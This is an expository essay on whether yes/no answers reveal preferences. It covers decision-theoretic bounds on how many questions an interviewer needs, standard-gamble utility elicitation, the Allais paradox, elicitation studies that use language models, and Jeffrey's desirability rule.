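# Eliciting preferences through yes/no questions: what verbal answers reveal about preference

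## What it means to identify preference with verbal answers

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions. Pollsters ask voters whether they would rather have lower taxes or better roads, and doctors ask a patient whether she would accept a risky operation for the chance of a longer life. Often the question allows only a "yes" or a "no", and the answers then go into a forecast or a treatment plan as though they were the preferences themselves. Whether that step is legitimate depends on what a preference is and how much of it ordinary language can express. Decision theorists, who study what it is to choose well, and philosophers of economics disagree about both.

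Suppose a woman's sister asks her in October, "Would you prefer to have Christmas at our house this year?" She says yes and means it, picturing a day when somebody else cooks. In December she realizes that the visit also involves a five-hour drive, and that their father, who lives round the corner from her and can no longer travel, will eat his dinner alone. She now wants to stay at home. She already cared about her father in October, but she now has a fuller view of what she said yes to. Saying that she preferred the visit then and has since changed her mind therefore describes the episode badly.

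A *preference relation* ranks alternatives two at a time, with A ≻ B meaning that A is preferred to B. It is *complete* if it ranks every pair, and *transitive* if A ≻ B and B ≻ C together imply A ≻ C. A *utility function* u represents such a relation by assigning numbers to the alternatives so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. If there are finitely many alternatives and no ties, a utility function exists exactly when the relation is complete and transitive. A relation with a utility function has both properties because the ordering of distinct numbers is complete and transitive. Conversely, if the relation has both properties, we can let u(A) be the number of alternatives ranked below A. If A ≻ B, then by transitivity everything ranked below B is also ranked below A, and so is B itself, so u(A) > u(B).

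Numbers of this kind indicate only the order in which a person ranks the options. Theories of choice under risk also require the person to rank gambles by *expected utility*, the sum Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), in which the utility of each possible outcome xᵢ is weighted by its probability pᵢ.

"Christmas at our house" does not fully specify an alternative, because many different Christmases fit that description. A *history* is a complete course of events, past and future, including the state of the roads and how the father spends his evening. People cannot choose histories directly, because histories include things they do not control, such as the weather. They can choose a *strategy*, a rule that fixes what to do after every possible sequence of observations. Part of the woman's strategy might be "Drive up on the 24th unless his cough is worse; if it is, telephone the neighbour, and if the neighbour is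 away, stay." A full strategy would continue until it covered everything she might ever learn.

A person's *stated preference* is what she says she wants or would choose, and her *revealed preference* is the ranking that an observer infers from what she actually chooses. Neither is the same as her happiness. The economist Friedman (2009), in *ambiguity of utility*, separates two uses of the word "utility". For Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians, it meant roughly happiness, and their theory told people to act so as to make total happiness as large as possible. For an economist, a utility function describes how a person will act, so if an apple has more utility for someone than an orange, that person will take the apple when offered both. Friedman thinks the two uses are related because he expects people to choose what makes them happy, though he grants that cynics and psychologists may disagree.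 Neither use refers to what people say. Someone who infers a preference from a "yes" is relying on what the person says, which may agree with both happiness and choice or with neither.

### The identification thesis

Put as a biconditional, the *identification thesis* is this:

> A person prefers A to B if and only if that person would answer "yes" when asked, "Do you prefer A to B?"

The word "would" is needed because most of the possible questions will never be asked. The thesis concerns how people are disposed to answer, whether or not anyone asks them.

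Each direction of the biconditional can fail without the other. The October "yes" is a counterexample to the inference from answer to preference. Counterexamples to the inference from preference to answer are even easier to find. Someone who speaks no Portuguese may not say yes when offered something he wants in Portuguese, and a polite guest may turn down the last slice even though he wants it. A defender of the biconditional will want to add conditions: the person must understand the language, have no motive to be polite, be paying attention, and perhaps know about the father. These conditions are sensible, but the defender needs a reason for adding each one, and the natural reason is that without it the answer would misreport what the person wants. This reasoning already relies on a notion of preference that does not come from the answers.

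The implications of the thesis depend on how strongly a person means it. On the *definitional* reading, to prefer A to B is just to be disposed to say "yes", and there is no further fact that the answer could misreport. The woman therefore preferred the visit in October and home in December, and neither answer could have been mistaken.

The *evidential* reading is weaker. Here the preference is one thing and the answer another, and the answer raises the probability that the preference is there. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose that half of the people whom a host invites want to come, that those who want to come say "yes" nine times in ten, and that those who do not want to come say "yes" three times in ten out of politeness. By Bayes' theorem the probability that a guest who says "yes" wants to come is

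(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

The "yes" raised the host's probability that the guest is eager from one half to three quarters. It would not have changed that probability if reluctant guests said "yes" as often as eager ones. Strictly speaking, the evidential and definitional readings are incompatible, because an answer cannot be fallible evidence of a preference if it is that preference.

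Finally, on the *proxy* reading, answers are a usable stand-in for preferences for a particular purpose. A caterer who asks sixty guests whether they would prefer fish to beef can use their answers without a theory of the mind, because she only needs the number of fish to be about right. If a few guests misjudge their appetite in each direction, the errors will largely cancel. The same error rate would be intolerable in a surgeon who asked each patient one question and operated based on the answer. Whether answers will work as a proxy depends on how serious the mistakes are and whether they all go in the same direction.

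An objection to one of these readings may not affect the others. If "misunderstand" has its usual meaning, the fact that people sometimes misunderstand a question refutes the definitional reading, but it only gives someone who holds the evidential reading a reason to lower the 0.9. Similarly, a survey that predicts behaviour very well supports using answers as evidence or as a proxy, but it doesn't show that preference consists in those answers.

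### A sceptic and a realist

The difficulties of the definitional reading appear in a dispute between a sceptic and a realist about whether people have utility functions at all. The dispute starts from the seemingly harmless claim that maximising expected utility is the right thing to do almost by definition. The argument is that anyone who optimises must be optimising something, and "expected utility" is just the name for it.

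The sceptic replies that this assumes a structure that people lack. A person's preferences form a graph, with a point for each hypothetical situation and an arrow for each preference between two of them. The sceptic holds that for any actual human being this graph has gaps, where the person ranks neither situation above the other, and that it can contain loops. For example, someone might prefer the seaside to the mountains, the mountains to a city, and a city to the seaside. A utility function would then need u(seaside) > u(mountains) > u(city) > u(seaside), which is impossible, so at least one arrow must be reversed. Reversing the last one puts the seaside on top, reversing the first puts the mountains there, and reversing the middle one puts the city there. The sceptic knows of no canonical way to choose among these repairs. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* offers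 an algorithm that changes such graphs as little as possible, but each of the three repairs reverses a single arrow, so counting changes would not decide between them.

*A confusion about preference orderings* points out that people tend to read an arrow both as "the agent prefers this to that" and as "the agent will only ever move in this direction". These meanings differ for any agent that can plan. Imagine a nurse who prefers her present job to being a penniless student, and prefers being a surgeon to both, but can only become a surgeon by being a penniless student first. She resigns and enrols, against the arrow between job and study, and nothing is wrong with her preferences. An observer who inferred from her resignation that she prefers poverty to a salary would be mistaken, because she accepted poverty only as a step towards becoming a surgeon. An apparent loop may arise in the same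 way, and then it needs no repair. The sceptic claims that some loops will remain after an observer has allowed for such cases, and the point about planning doesn't rule that out.

The realist begins by arguing that one could in principle build an artefact that maximises expected utility and yet behaves exactly like a given person, including the person's loops and hesitations. Given the person's reaction to every possible sequence of events, the utility function assigns 1 to any history in which the artefact does at each point what the person would have done, and 0 to every other history. An artefact that maximises this function will answer every hypothetical question as the person would. The realist concedes that this result is trivial and useless, since the artefact stands in for the person without improving on them. The sceptic agrees that the construction is possible, but says the aim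 was to represent the structure of the person's preferences so that a process more capable than the person could act on them. Their agreement counts against the definitional reading more than either of them remarks, because the function reproduces every "yes" and every "no", yet neither of them thinks it describes what the person wants.

The realist then objects that the points of the graph are situations, which are the wrong things to rank. A preference should be an order on whole histories, or better still on strategies, since what is good about a situation depends on what led to it and on what can follow. The sceptic accepts histories but sees no gain, because people will have loops among histories too. The realist answers that this follows only if one equates preference with choice, which is prone to whim. The sceptic's whole case rests on the reply that whims are all anyone can observe,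 and that nobody yet knows whether there is a canonical way to regularise them into something coherent.

The realist regards a person as a system that would react in various ways to various interactions, most of which never take place. We can certainly say what the person answered, or would answer, to a question in English. But what the words mean is a little uncertain, and how deeply the person has understood them is more uncertain still, so the answer is not a reaction to the alternatives themselves. Comparing preferences would require setting one enormous formal strategy against another, and the naive method substitutes "yes" and "no" answers to short English sentences. For example, someone might be asked whether it is better to save one more life. If the life belongs to the parent of a small child, saving it also changes the child's life, and if food is scarce, an extra survivor leaves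 less for the others. The question specifies none of this, and the person answers anyway. The realist grants that no adequate formal account exists of what it would be to ask the real question, but says this does not justify treating as the preference whatever someone said in reply to an easier question, asked in no specified manner.

The realist treats strategies as formal objects and never suggested that anybody should play them out. The sceptic therefore misunderstands the proposal when he doubts that strategies help on the grounds that people put into simulated games, instead of interviews, would still reverse themselves or break down. The strategies are too large for a human being to comprehend, which is one reason why questioning people cannot define what they prefer. According to the realist, accuracy is lost in two steps. Whoever words the original question simplifies the consequences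 and so loses precision, and the person who hears the simplified question may then get even that one wrong. Incoherent answers can enter at the second step. They are noise in the measurement and do not imply that the preference being measured is noisy.

The sceptic reasonably replies that we cannot speak of noise without at least a conceptual way to tell it from signal, and asks whether the realist also believes in an ideal market price, of which the prices traders actually pay are a corrupted copy. The realist declines the comparison because he does not understand market prices well enough, and admits that he has no solution to propose. He claims only that anyone who counts errors as part of the preference ignores the fact that they are errors. He points to the familiar experience of discovering that one has answered wrongly, and says that people who discover this would rather nobody treated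 the wrong answer as correct by definition.

This relies on a distinction between the correct answer to a question and the answer somebody gives. Nobody disputes this distinction in arithmetic. If a gunman will shoot a dog unless a bystander says that two and two make five, she should say it, but the sum is still four. The bystander speaks falsely on purpose, whereas the woman in October was sincere, but in both cases what led to the words is separate from what would make them correct. On the realist's view, an inquiry into preference seeks correct answers, mostly to questions too big for any human to ask or answer. It is comparatively easy to define what a person would in fact say, starting from the physics of the person, but that doesn't define what the correct answer would be.

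The realist dismisses the comparison with market prices too quickly. A price is a fact about what traders do, and if preferences are like that, there is no correct answer apart from the answers people give. The comparison with arithmetic can't settle whether they are, because everyone already agrees that a sum has a correct answer of its own. The appeal to recognised error is also less independent than it looks, since "I was wrong in October" is another verbal answer, which a sceptic can dismiss as a whim like the others. But it is still a problem for the definitional reading, which identifies preferences with verbal answers. Most people, if asked, would say that their mistakes should not count. Anyone who treats all of their answers as authoritative must accept that one too, and must then set some of the others aside without being told which.

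The sceptic is not committed to the definitional reading. His claim that whims are all anyone can observe is about evidence. A meteorologist who has only thermometers to go by does not conclude that temperature is the height of a column of mercury, but she does need a theory that connects the two. The sceptic fairly complains that the realist has no such theory for preferences. The sceptic and the realist could agree that a "yes" does not define a preference and still disagree about whether there is a single coherent thing that it could be evidence of.

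### Three views of what a preference is

That remaining disagreement is partly about the nature of preference, on which there are three main views. On the behavioural view a preference is a pattern of choice, as it is for the economist in Friedman's account of utility. A "yes" to a hypothetical question is then at best a forecast of the pattern. It is a piece of behaviour too, of course, but what the speaker has chosen is a word, and a word is usually much cheaper than a Christmas. (Whether choices are in fact a better guide than words is a separate and partly empirical matter.)

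On the mentalist view, a preference is a comparative evaluation in the mind. The person judges A better than B, taking into account everything that matters to her, and this judgement helps explain what she does and says. This view suits the realist, because a person can misreport an evaluation, and can also make a mistaken one on the spot when half the facts are missing. But the realist must still explain cases like that of the woman in October. If she had never weighed the visit against her father's evening, it is unclear whether she yet had any evaluation for her "yes" to misreport.

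The dispositional view lies between these. It holds that a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, and that different things may underlie this disposition in different people. One man may take the apple because he likes the taste and another because his doctor has forbidden him oranges, and a firm or committee may have the same disposition without a single mind behind it. The identification thesis is a narrow dispositional view that treats one manifestation, answering "yes" to a question, as the whole disposition. But a disposition can ordinarily exist even when something prevents a particular manifestation of it. A glass wrapped in newspaper is still fragile though it would survive a fall, and a guest may want the last slice but be too polite to say so.

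## How many yes/no answers a preference takes

Suppose that none of these obstacles exists, and that everybody understands every question (a large assumption about ordinary language) and answers it correctly. An interviewer who can ask only yes/no questions will still need a certain number of them to find out what somebody prefers, and we can calculate that number.

### Counting the answers

After k yes/no answers the interviewer holds one of at most 2ᵏ possible transcripts, so k answers can tell apart at most 2ᵏ different preferences. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 ways to rank n alternatives without ties. An interviewer who wants to be sure of finding the right ranking, whatever it is, therefore needs

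2ᵏ ≥ n!, that is, k ≥ log₂(n!).

For ten alternatives, n! is 3,628,800 and its base-2 logarithm is about 21.8, so 21 questions are too few, however the interviewer chooses them. The same bound applies to sorting a list by comparing pairs of items. *An information theoretic necessary condition for perfect reconstruction* (2023) derives it by treating the unknown order as a random permutation and each comparison as information extracted from it. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, report that the Ford-Johnson algorithm, a method from 1959, attains the bound for up to eleven items, so 22 questions are enough for ten alternatives. For twelve items the bound is 29, but every method needs at least 30 comparisons in the worst case.

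An answer gives a full *bit* of information, as much as one toss of a fair coin, only if "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. If the interviewer was already 90 percent sure of a "yes", the answer gives 0.47 of a bit on average. Asking someone whether she would prefer a pay rise to a pay cut gives almost no information, because the interviewer can already predict the answer.

Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, so an interviewer who finishes after 22 questions has asked about fewer than half of them and infers the rest by assuming that preferences are transitive. But an interviewer who skips every question that transitivity already settles can never discover a loop like the sceptic's, because the answer that would complete the loop is to one of the skipped questions. Without that assumption, there are 2⁴⁵ possible patterns of preference among the ten alternatives, and finding the right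 one takes all 45 questions.

The number of questions grows quickly when the alternatives are strategies. Suppose that before Christmas the woman will find out whether her father's cough is worse, whether the neighbour is away and whether there is snow on the road, and will then either drive or stay. The three observations have 8 possible combinations of results. A strategy assigns one of the two actions to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 strategies, and ranking them takes at least log₂(256!) questions, which rounds up to 1,684. At ten seconds a question, the interview would last almost five hours. With ten observations there are 1,024 combinations and 2¹⁰²⁴ strategies, a number with 309 digits. This supports the realist's claim that strategies are too large for a human being to comprehend.

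But she does not need the whole ranking to act. If she compares complete strategies two at a time, finding the best one takes at least 255 questions, because each of the others must lose at least once. Eight questions are enough if each asks about one case, such as "If his cough is worse, the neighbour is at home and the road is clear, would you rather drive than stay?" This works only if what she wants in one case does not depend on what she would do in the others. If she has promised her sister at least an even chance of a visit, for example, her eight answers may produce a strategy she rejects.

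### The standard gamble

The most influential assumptions of this kind come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s worked out when a person ranks lotteries by expected utility. The person's preferences among lotteries must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy two more axioms:

- *Continuity.* If A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between B for sure and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
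- *Independence.* If A ≻ B, then for any C and any p above zero the person also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C".

Anyone who satisfies all four conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility for some utility function u, and choosing a zero and a unit determines u completely. Usually the worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. A lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise then has expected utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. To measure the utility of some other outcome x, the interviewer offers the *standard gamble* by asking, "Would you take this lottery between the best and worst outcomes rather than x for sure?" Leaving indifference aside, a "yes" means u(x) is below p and a "no" means it is above. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr,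 2000) describes a medical version in which the patient imagines living with a certain health condition and considers a pill that either cures it or causes a painless death.

The interviewer can close in on u(x) by halving the interval each time. Suppose that u(x) is really 0.62. At p = 1/2 the person refuses the lottery, which places u(x) between 1/2 and 1. She accepts at 3/4 and again at 5/8, and refuses at 9/16, 19/32, 39/64 and 79/128. After seven answers the interviewer knows that u(x) lies between 79/128 and 80/128. With ten outcomes there are 8 intermediate utilities to find, so 8 × 7 = 56 questions pin each of them to an interval of width 1/128. (Picking out the best and the worst takes another 13: five to split the outcomes into winners and losers, four to find the best winner and four to find the worst loser.)

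Fifty-six questions is more than twice the 22 that a plain ranking takes, but the answers also rank infinitely many pairs of lotteries over the ten outcomes. If the interviewer uses the midpoint of each interval as the outcome's utility, the estimated expected utility of any lottery is off by at most 1/256. The answers therefore rank every pair of lotteries whose estimates differ by more than 1/128.

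A strategy is also a lottery, provided the interviewer knows how likely each sequence of observations is. The woman's three observations and two actions produce 16 outcomes, such as driving through snow while the neighbour is away, and measuring their utilities takes 14 × 7 = 98 questions. Ten observations would take 14,322 questions, which is finite but would make a very long interview. This method saves questions but relies on the axioms, and strategies that differ only in an unlikely case may be too close in expected utility for the measurements to order them.

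Outcomes may themselves be too numerous to measure one by one. A holiday with ten attributes (price, climate, length of flight and so on), each at five levels, has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible versions, and bisection on each would take more than 68 million questions. The standard remedy is to assume that utility is additive. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, write it as

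u(x) = Σ λᵢvᵢ(xᵢ),

where vᵢ scores the levels of attribute i from 0 to 1 and the weight λᵢ measures how much that attribute matters. An interviewer can find the scores with gambles about a single attribute, holding the rest fixed. That takes 3 intermediate levels × 7 answers × 10 attributes = 210 questions. The weights require gambles about complete holidays in which one attribute is at its best and the others stay at the worst level, ten in all, for another 70 questions. So 280 answers replace 68 million. The questions about single attributes are also easier, since people have trouble keeping more than five or six attributes in mind at once.

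The additive form is correct only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute the same probabilities taken separately. The father's Christmas violates this condition. Suppose that in one lottery a coin toss decides whether his daughter and the neighbour both visit him or neither does, and in another it decides which of the two visits. Each visitor comes with probability one half in both lotteries, but he eats alone half the time in the first and never in the second. A daughter who mainly wants him to have company will not be indifferent between them, so no weights can represent her preference. Braziunas and Boutilier handle such cases by grouping attributes that interact and adding up the utilities of the groups. Merging two of the ten holiday attributes raises the total from 280 questions to 392, because their 25 combinations now need their own scores.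 If every attribute interacts with every other, the total returns to 68 million.

### Correct answers that no utility function fits

The independence axiom is the one that people most famously violate. The French economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices in the 1950s. One is between a million dollars for sure and a lottery with an 89 percent chance of a million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The other is between an 11 percent chance of a million and a 10 percent chance of five million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the sure million and then prefer the 10 percent chance of five million. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. If they ranked lotteries by expected utility, the sure million would imply

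u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

while the other choice would imply

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

No utility function satisfies both answers, but neither has to be a mistake. A person may well care about being certain of getting a million. If she does, both her answers are true, and the theory that turns them into numbers doesn't describe her.

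Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility performed well when outcomes were far from certain but failed near certainty for about 40 percent of their subjects. This is a problem for the standard gamble because one of its two options is always certain.

Interviewers can get inconsistent answers when they measure the same utility in two ways. The probability method offers a choice between a fixed sure outcome and a gamble, and varies p, the chance of winning the gamble, until the person is indifferent. The certainty method holds p fixed and varies the sure amount. Suppose somebody says that $40 for sure is as good to her as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If she is then offered $40 and asked what chance of $100 would be as good, she should say one half. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility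 Measurement*, asked the same people linked pairs of these questions, in both orders and for both gains and losses, and found serious inconsistencies in all four experiments.

They concluded that random error would produce bias, but not the bias they observed. They favor the explanation that people's reference point shifts. When the $40 stays fixed, people start to treat it as theirs, so they see the lottery as a chance to gain $60 at the risk of losing $40. This makes people more cautious, and they demand better odds. Chajewska and colleagues note from earlier research that, even within the probability version, the final utility depends on whether the interviewer halves the interval, alternates between high and low probabilities or lowers p a little at a time.

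*Lottery Equivalents* proposes comparing lotteries with other lotteries instead of with certain outcomes. This keeps the yes/no format and changes only what the questions compare, which seems to be where the problem lies. Letting people reply in full sentences would not remove the Allais pattern, because they would still choose the sure million and explain why.

### Choosing the next question

Measuring a whole utility function is often unnecessary. A patient who has to choose among three treatments needs to know which is best for her, and most of her utilities may have no bearing on that. Chajewska and colleagues built a procedure around this observation. It begins with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from other people, and updates it after each answer. The next question is the one with the highest *value of information*:

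The expected value of asking a yes/no question is P(yes) × (value of the best decision after "yes") + P(no) × (value of the best decision after "no") − (value of the best decision now).

The interview stops when the expected loss from acting on the current recommendation falls below a chosen threshold.

They tested the procedure on decisions about prenatal diagnosis, where a test can detect a chromosomal abnormality but may cause a miscarriage. The model had 108 outcomes, so bisection would have taken 106 × 7 = 742 questions. They had the utilities of 51 pregnant women, and used four fifths of them to estimate the prior and the rest to test the procedure. It needed between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, or between 5.9 and 9.0 with a stricter threshold. The average loss after the last question was at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.015 under the stricter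 threshold, although one of the worst cases lost 0.28. The questions also tended to lie well away from the point of indifference, where people find it hardest to answer. These results are consistent with the counting bound, because finding a good decision takes less information than finding a utility function, and the prior had already supplied some of that information. The simulated answers came from stored utility functions, so the results don't show how well the procedure would work with tired or confused patients.

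Looking only one question ahead can go wrong. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with seven outcomes, the first six arranged in a circle. The user values two neighbouring outcomes in the circle highly (utility around 0.95) and the other four very little (around 0.05). Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the user prefers. For each pair, one decision produces either outcome with equal probability. A seventh decision guarantees the seventh outcome, worth about 0.75.

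Suppose the interviewer asks whether the user loves outcome 4, and the answer is yes. The pair is then either 3 and 4 or 4 and 5. Betting on 3 and 4 yields 0.95 if it is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, an average of 0.725, which is still worse than the safe 0.75. A "no" wouldn't change the decision either. Since no single answer can change it, every question has a value of zero, and a procedure that looks only one step ahead asks nothing and recommends the safe option. But three well-chosen questions always identify the pair and raise the expected utility to about 0.95. They are well worth asking even though Boutilier deducts 0.02 per question.

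Boutilier therefore treats the interview as a single problem of planning under uncertainty, with a penalty for each question and a small probability that the answer is wrong. He acknowledges that his approximate implementation sometimes looped or asked nonsensical questions. When there is no population from which to estimate a distribution, Braziunas and Boutilier keep every utility function consistent with the answers so far and recommend the option whose largest possible loss over those functions is smallest.

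### Questions written by language models

All of these methods require somebody to list the outcomes or attributes beforehand. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, used GPT-4, then a leading language model, to do this. In their framework, GATE (generative active task elicitation), the model interviews a person and then predicts their judgements on new cases. They compared yes/no questions ("Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?") with open-ended questions about topics such as hobbies, and with invented examples, such as a made-up article that the participant could accept or reject. The 388 participants each had five minutes, in one of three domains: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings look like valid email addresses. Other participants wrote a description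 of their preferences instead or, for the articles only, labelled existing examples.

The score measured how much the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual judgement improved, with more credit for early improvements. Yes/no questions did better than written descriptions in all three domains, though the groups were too small to establish this in the stolen bread domain. Open-ended questions did particularly well for articles, where they clearly beat labelling. In the email domain, written descriptions were slightly worse than no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu".

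Li and colleagues let participants reply at any length in every condition, and many gave more than a yes or no. Asked whether it would be ethical to steal bread for a starving child, one person said yes and explained why. Another, asked about email addresses, said that subdomains and underscores were allowed but plus signs were not. The experiment therefore shows that yes/no questions are a good way to get people talking, but not how well "yes" and "no" alone would have worked.

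Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, came closer to isolating it. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science. A statistical model assigns the reader a weight for each feature and adds the weights to get a total for each article, again assuming that preferences are additive. If the totals for two articles differ by d, the model gives the reader a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) of picking the higher one. The model selects the comparison with the highest expected information about the weights, and GPT-4 puts it into words. The reader chooses option A or option B, so each answer carries at most one bit.

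Between 39 and 48 people took part in each condition, again for five minutes, and the methods were tested on how well they predicted people's choices between 15 pairs of real articles. OPEN's questions led to better predictions than comparisons chosen by GPT-4. When GPT-4 also made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than either kind of comparison. The statistical model did better still, working from answers to its own A-or-B questions. People's own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices poorly compared with the weights the model had learned. In this one domain, a good model using one-bit answers predicted choices better than a cruder method using much richer answers. The comparison would be fairer if the statistical model could also have used the open-ended replies.

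Both systems are now a few model generations old, and later work has concentrated on which questions to ask. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) treats expected information gain, OPEN's criterion, as the standard way to choose a comparison. It lets people reply by setting bounds on several objectives at once, and its tests include planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) keeps the comparisons but aims them at what earlier information left unclear. In its user study, people taught a robot to carry coffee by answering ten comparisons per task, in some conditions after reading an explanation of which feature was still unclear, such as the distance from a laptop. The experimenters told participants what the robot's objectives should be, so the study tests how well people can convey a preference they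 were given, whereas the woman in October also had to work out what she wanted.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) measures what models miss when they interview a user. By default, the user in this benchmark only answers questions. In a variant of the summarisation task, the user may also comment unprompted, and success rates rise dramatically, often to nearly 100 percent. The models could evidently use the information once they had it, but had difficulty asking for it. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies one possible source of such gaps, which is that models differ in the kinds of information they tend to seek. Its simulation leaves out the wording of questions and answers.

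### What a richer format would buy

An interviewer can only ask a yes/no question about something they have already thought of, whereas an open question lets the woman mention her father. This is the format's most serious limitation, but an interviewer with enough time can overcome it. Even with no ideas, they could have her spell out any sentence by asking yes/no questions about its letters, which takes at most five questions per letter.

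Allowing more detailed answers does not reduce the large numbers much, either. If each reply were a choice among 1,024 possibilities, it would carry up to ten bits, and ranking the 256 strategies would still take at least 169 replies. For the strategies with ten observations, the number of replies would have more than 300 digits. Assuming expected utility reduced that problem to about fourteen thousand yes/no questions, but left near-ties unresolved. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from how many different preferences the interviewer is willing to consider possible, and little of it from limiting the answers to "yes" and "no".

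But an interview shortened by these assumptions can't show that they are false. The 98 answers about Christmas will produce a utility function for the woman whether or not she has one. To find out, the interviewer would have to ask the questions that a short interview leaves out because the theory already predicts their answers, such as both of Allais's choices or the pairs that transitivity had filled in.

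## What a question in ordinary language asks

Those calculations assumed that the interviewer and the respondent agree on what each question compares, but in ordinary conversation they seldom do. For example, a recruiter might ask an engineer, "Would you take a job abroad?" Like "Christmas at our house", "a job abroad" fits many histories, and whether the engineer would be glad he went depends on details the recruiter left out.

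### From histories to sentences

Philosophers commonly identify what a sentence expresses with the set of *possible worlds* in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way that things could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of the proposition that it rains at a certain time, which is the set of all worlds where it rains then. If we treat histories as worlds, "I take a job abroad" expresses an enormous set of them. In some the engineer learns Danish and marries there, and in others he comes home broke after four months. A more detailed sentence, "I take a two-year job in Copenhagen at my present salary," excludes most of these histories, but the rest still differ in ways he cares about, and no sentence that anyone could finish saying would narrow the set to one.

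A person could therefore rank all histories completely and transitively and still have no ranking of sentences. Logicians call the problem of getting from a ranking of histories to a ranking of sets of histories the *lifting problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes several rules for doing this, which differ mainly in where the words "every" and "some" appear. Suppose the job could turn out well, middling or badly, with utilities of 10, 2 and −8, and that staying at home has utility 0. Under one rule, the job ranks above staying only if every way of taking the job is better than every way of staying. Neither option then ranks above the other, because the job's good outcome is better than staying and its bad outcome is worse. Under another rule, the job ranks higher if, for every way of staying, some way of taking the job is better, which is true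 here. A cautious person who compares the worst history in each set will stay at home. So three engineers who agree about every history could still answer the recruiter differently if each compares the sets in a different way.

### Jeffrey's rule

None of these rules takes account of how likely the histories are. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed one in 1965 that does. Divide a sentence p into mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂, … in which it could be true, covering all of them. Its desirability is then

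Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p),

where P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given that p is true. If each pᵢ is a single history, its desirability is its utility, so the desirability of a sentence is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the histories that make it true.

An engineer who gives the good, middling and bad outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 should evaluate the job at

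0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × (−8) = 4.0,

which is better than 0, so he says "yes". A more pessimistic colleague with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gets

0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × (−8) = −1.4,

and says "no". They have the same utilities and disagree only about what jobs abroad are like. If they both keep the middling outcome at 0.3, the answer switches when the probability of the good outcome passes 5/18, or about 28 percent. A third engineer might share the first one's probabilities but assign the outcomes utilities of 1, −1 and −4. His average is −0.6, so he says "no" as well, and the recruiter cannot tell from that one word whether he expects the worst or just dislikes moving. A single answer mixes what a person believes with what he wants.

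The same thing happens within one person over time. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Lang and Van der Torre, someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the cook used old fish, and no longer wants it. Logicians who study such cases call this preference change. On Jeffrey's rule, the person's ranking of sentences has changed, but their ranking of histories may not have. That is also a better description of the woman who said yes to Christmas in October.

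Asking about more sentences helps, but even a complete ranking of them need not separate beliefs from desires. Imagine two more engineers, one calm and one anxious. The calm one thinks that the three outcomes of the job are equally likely and gives them utilities of 5, 0 and −5. The anxious one thinks that the good outcome has probability 1/2, the middling one 1/3 and the bad one 1/6, and gives them utilities of 10, 0 and −30. Jeffrey's rule then gives these desirabilities:

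| The job turns out … | Calm | Anxious |
|---|---|---|
| well | 5 | 10 |
| well or middling | 2.5 | 6 |
| middling | 0 | 0 |
| well or badly | 0 | 0 |
| in one of the three ways | 0 | 0 |
| middling or badly | −2.5 | −10 |
| badly | −5 | −30 |

Both columns have the sentences in the same order, so the two men will give the same answer to every question that compares two sentences. Yet one thinks success as likely as failure, while the other thinks success three times as likely as failure but dreads failure much more. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the main theorem about Jeffrey's rule, which shows what preferences must be like for the rule to represent them. The theorem allows pairs like this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since many of them want to infer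 people's beliefs from their preferences. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory is right about this, and that nobody should expect preferences alone to determine what a person believes.

An interviewer can tell the two engineers apart by supplying the probabilities herself, as in the standard gamble. She offers each of them a fair coin toss between the good outcome and the bad one. The calm engineer finds the toss exactly as attractive as the middling outcome, while the anxious engineer values it at −10 and refuses it. But the interviewer is then asking about a lottery, and the engineers must accept her probabilities in place of their own.

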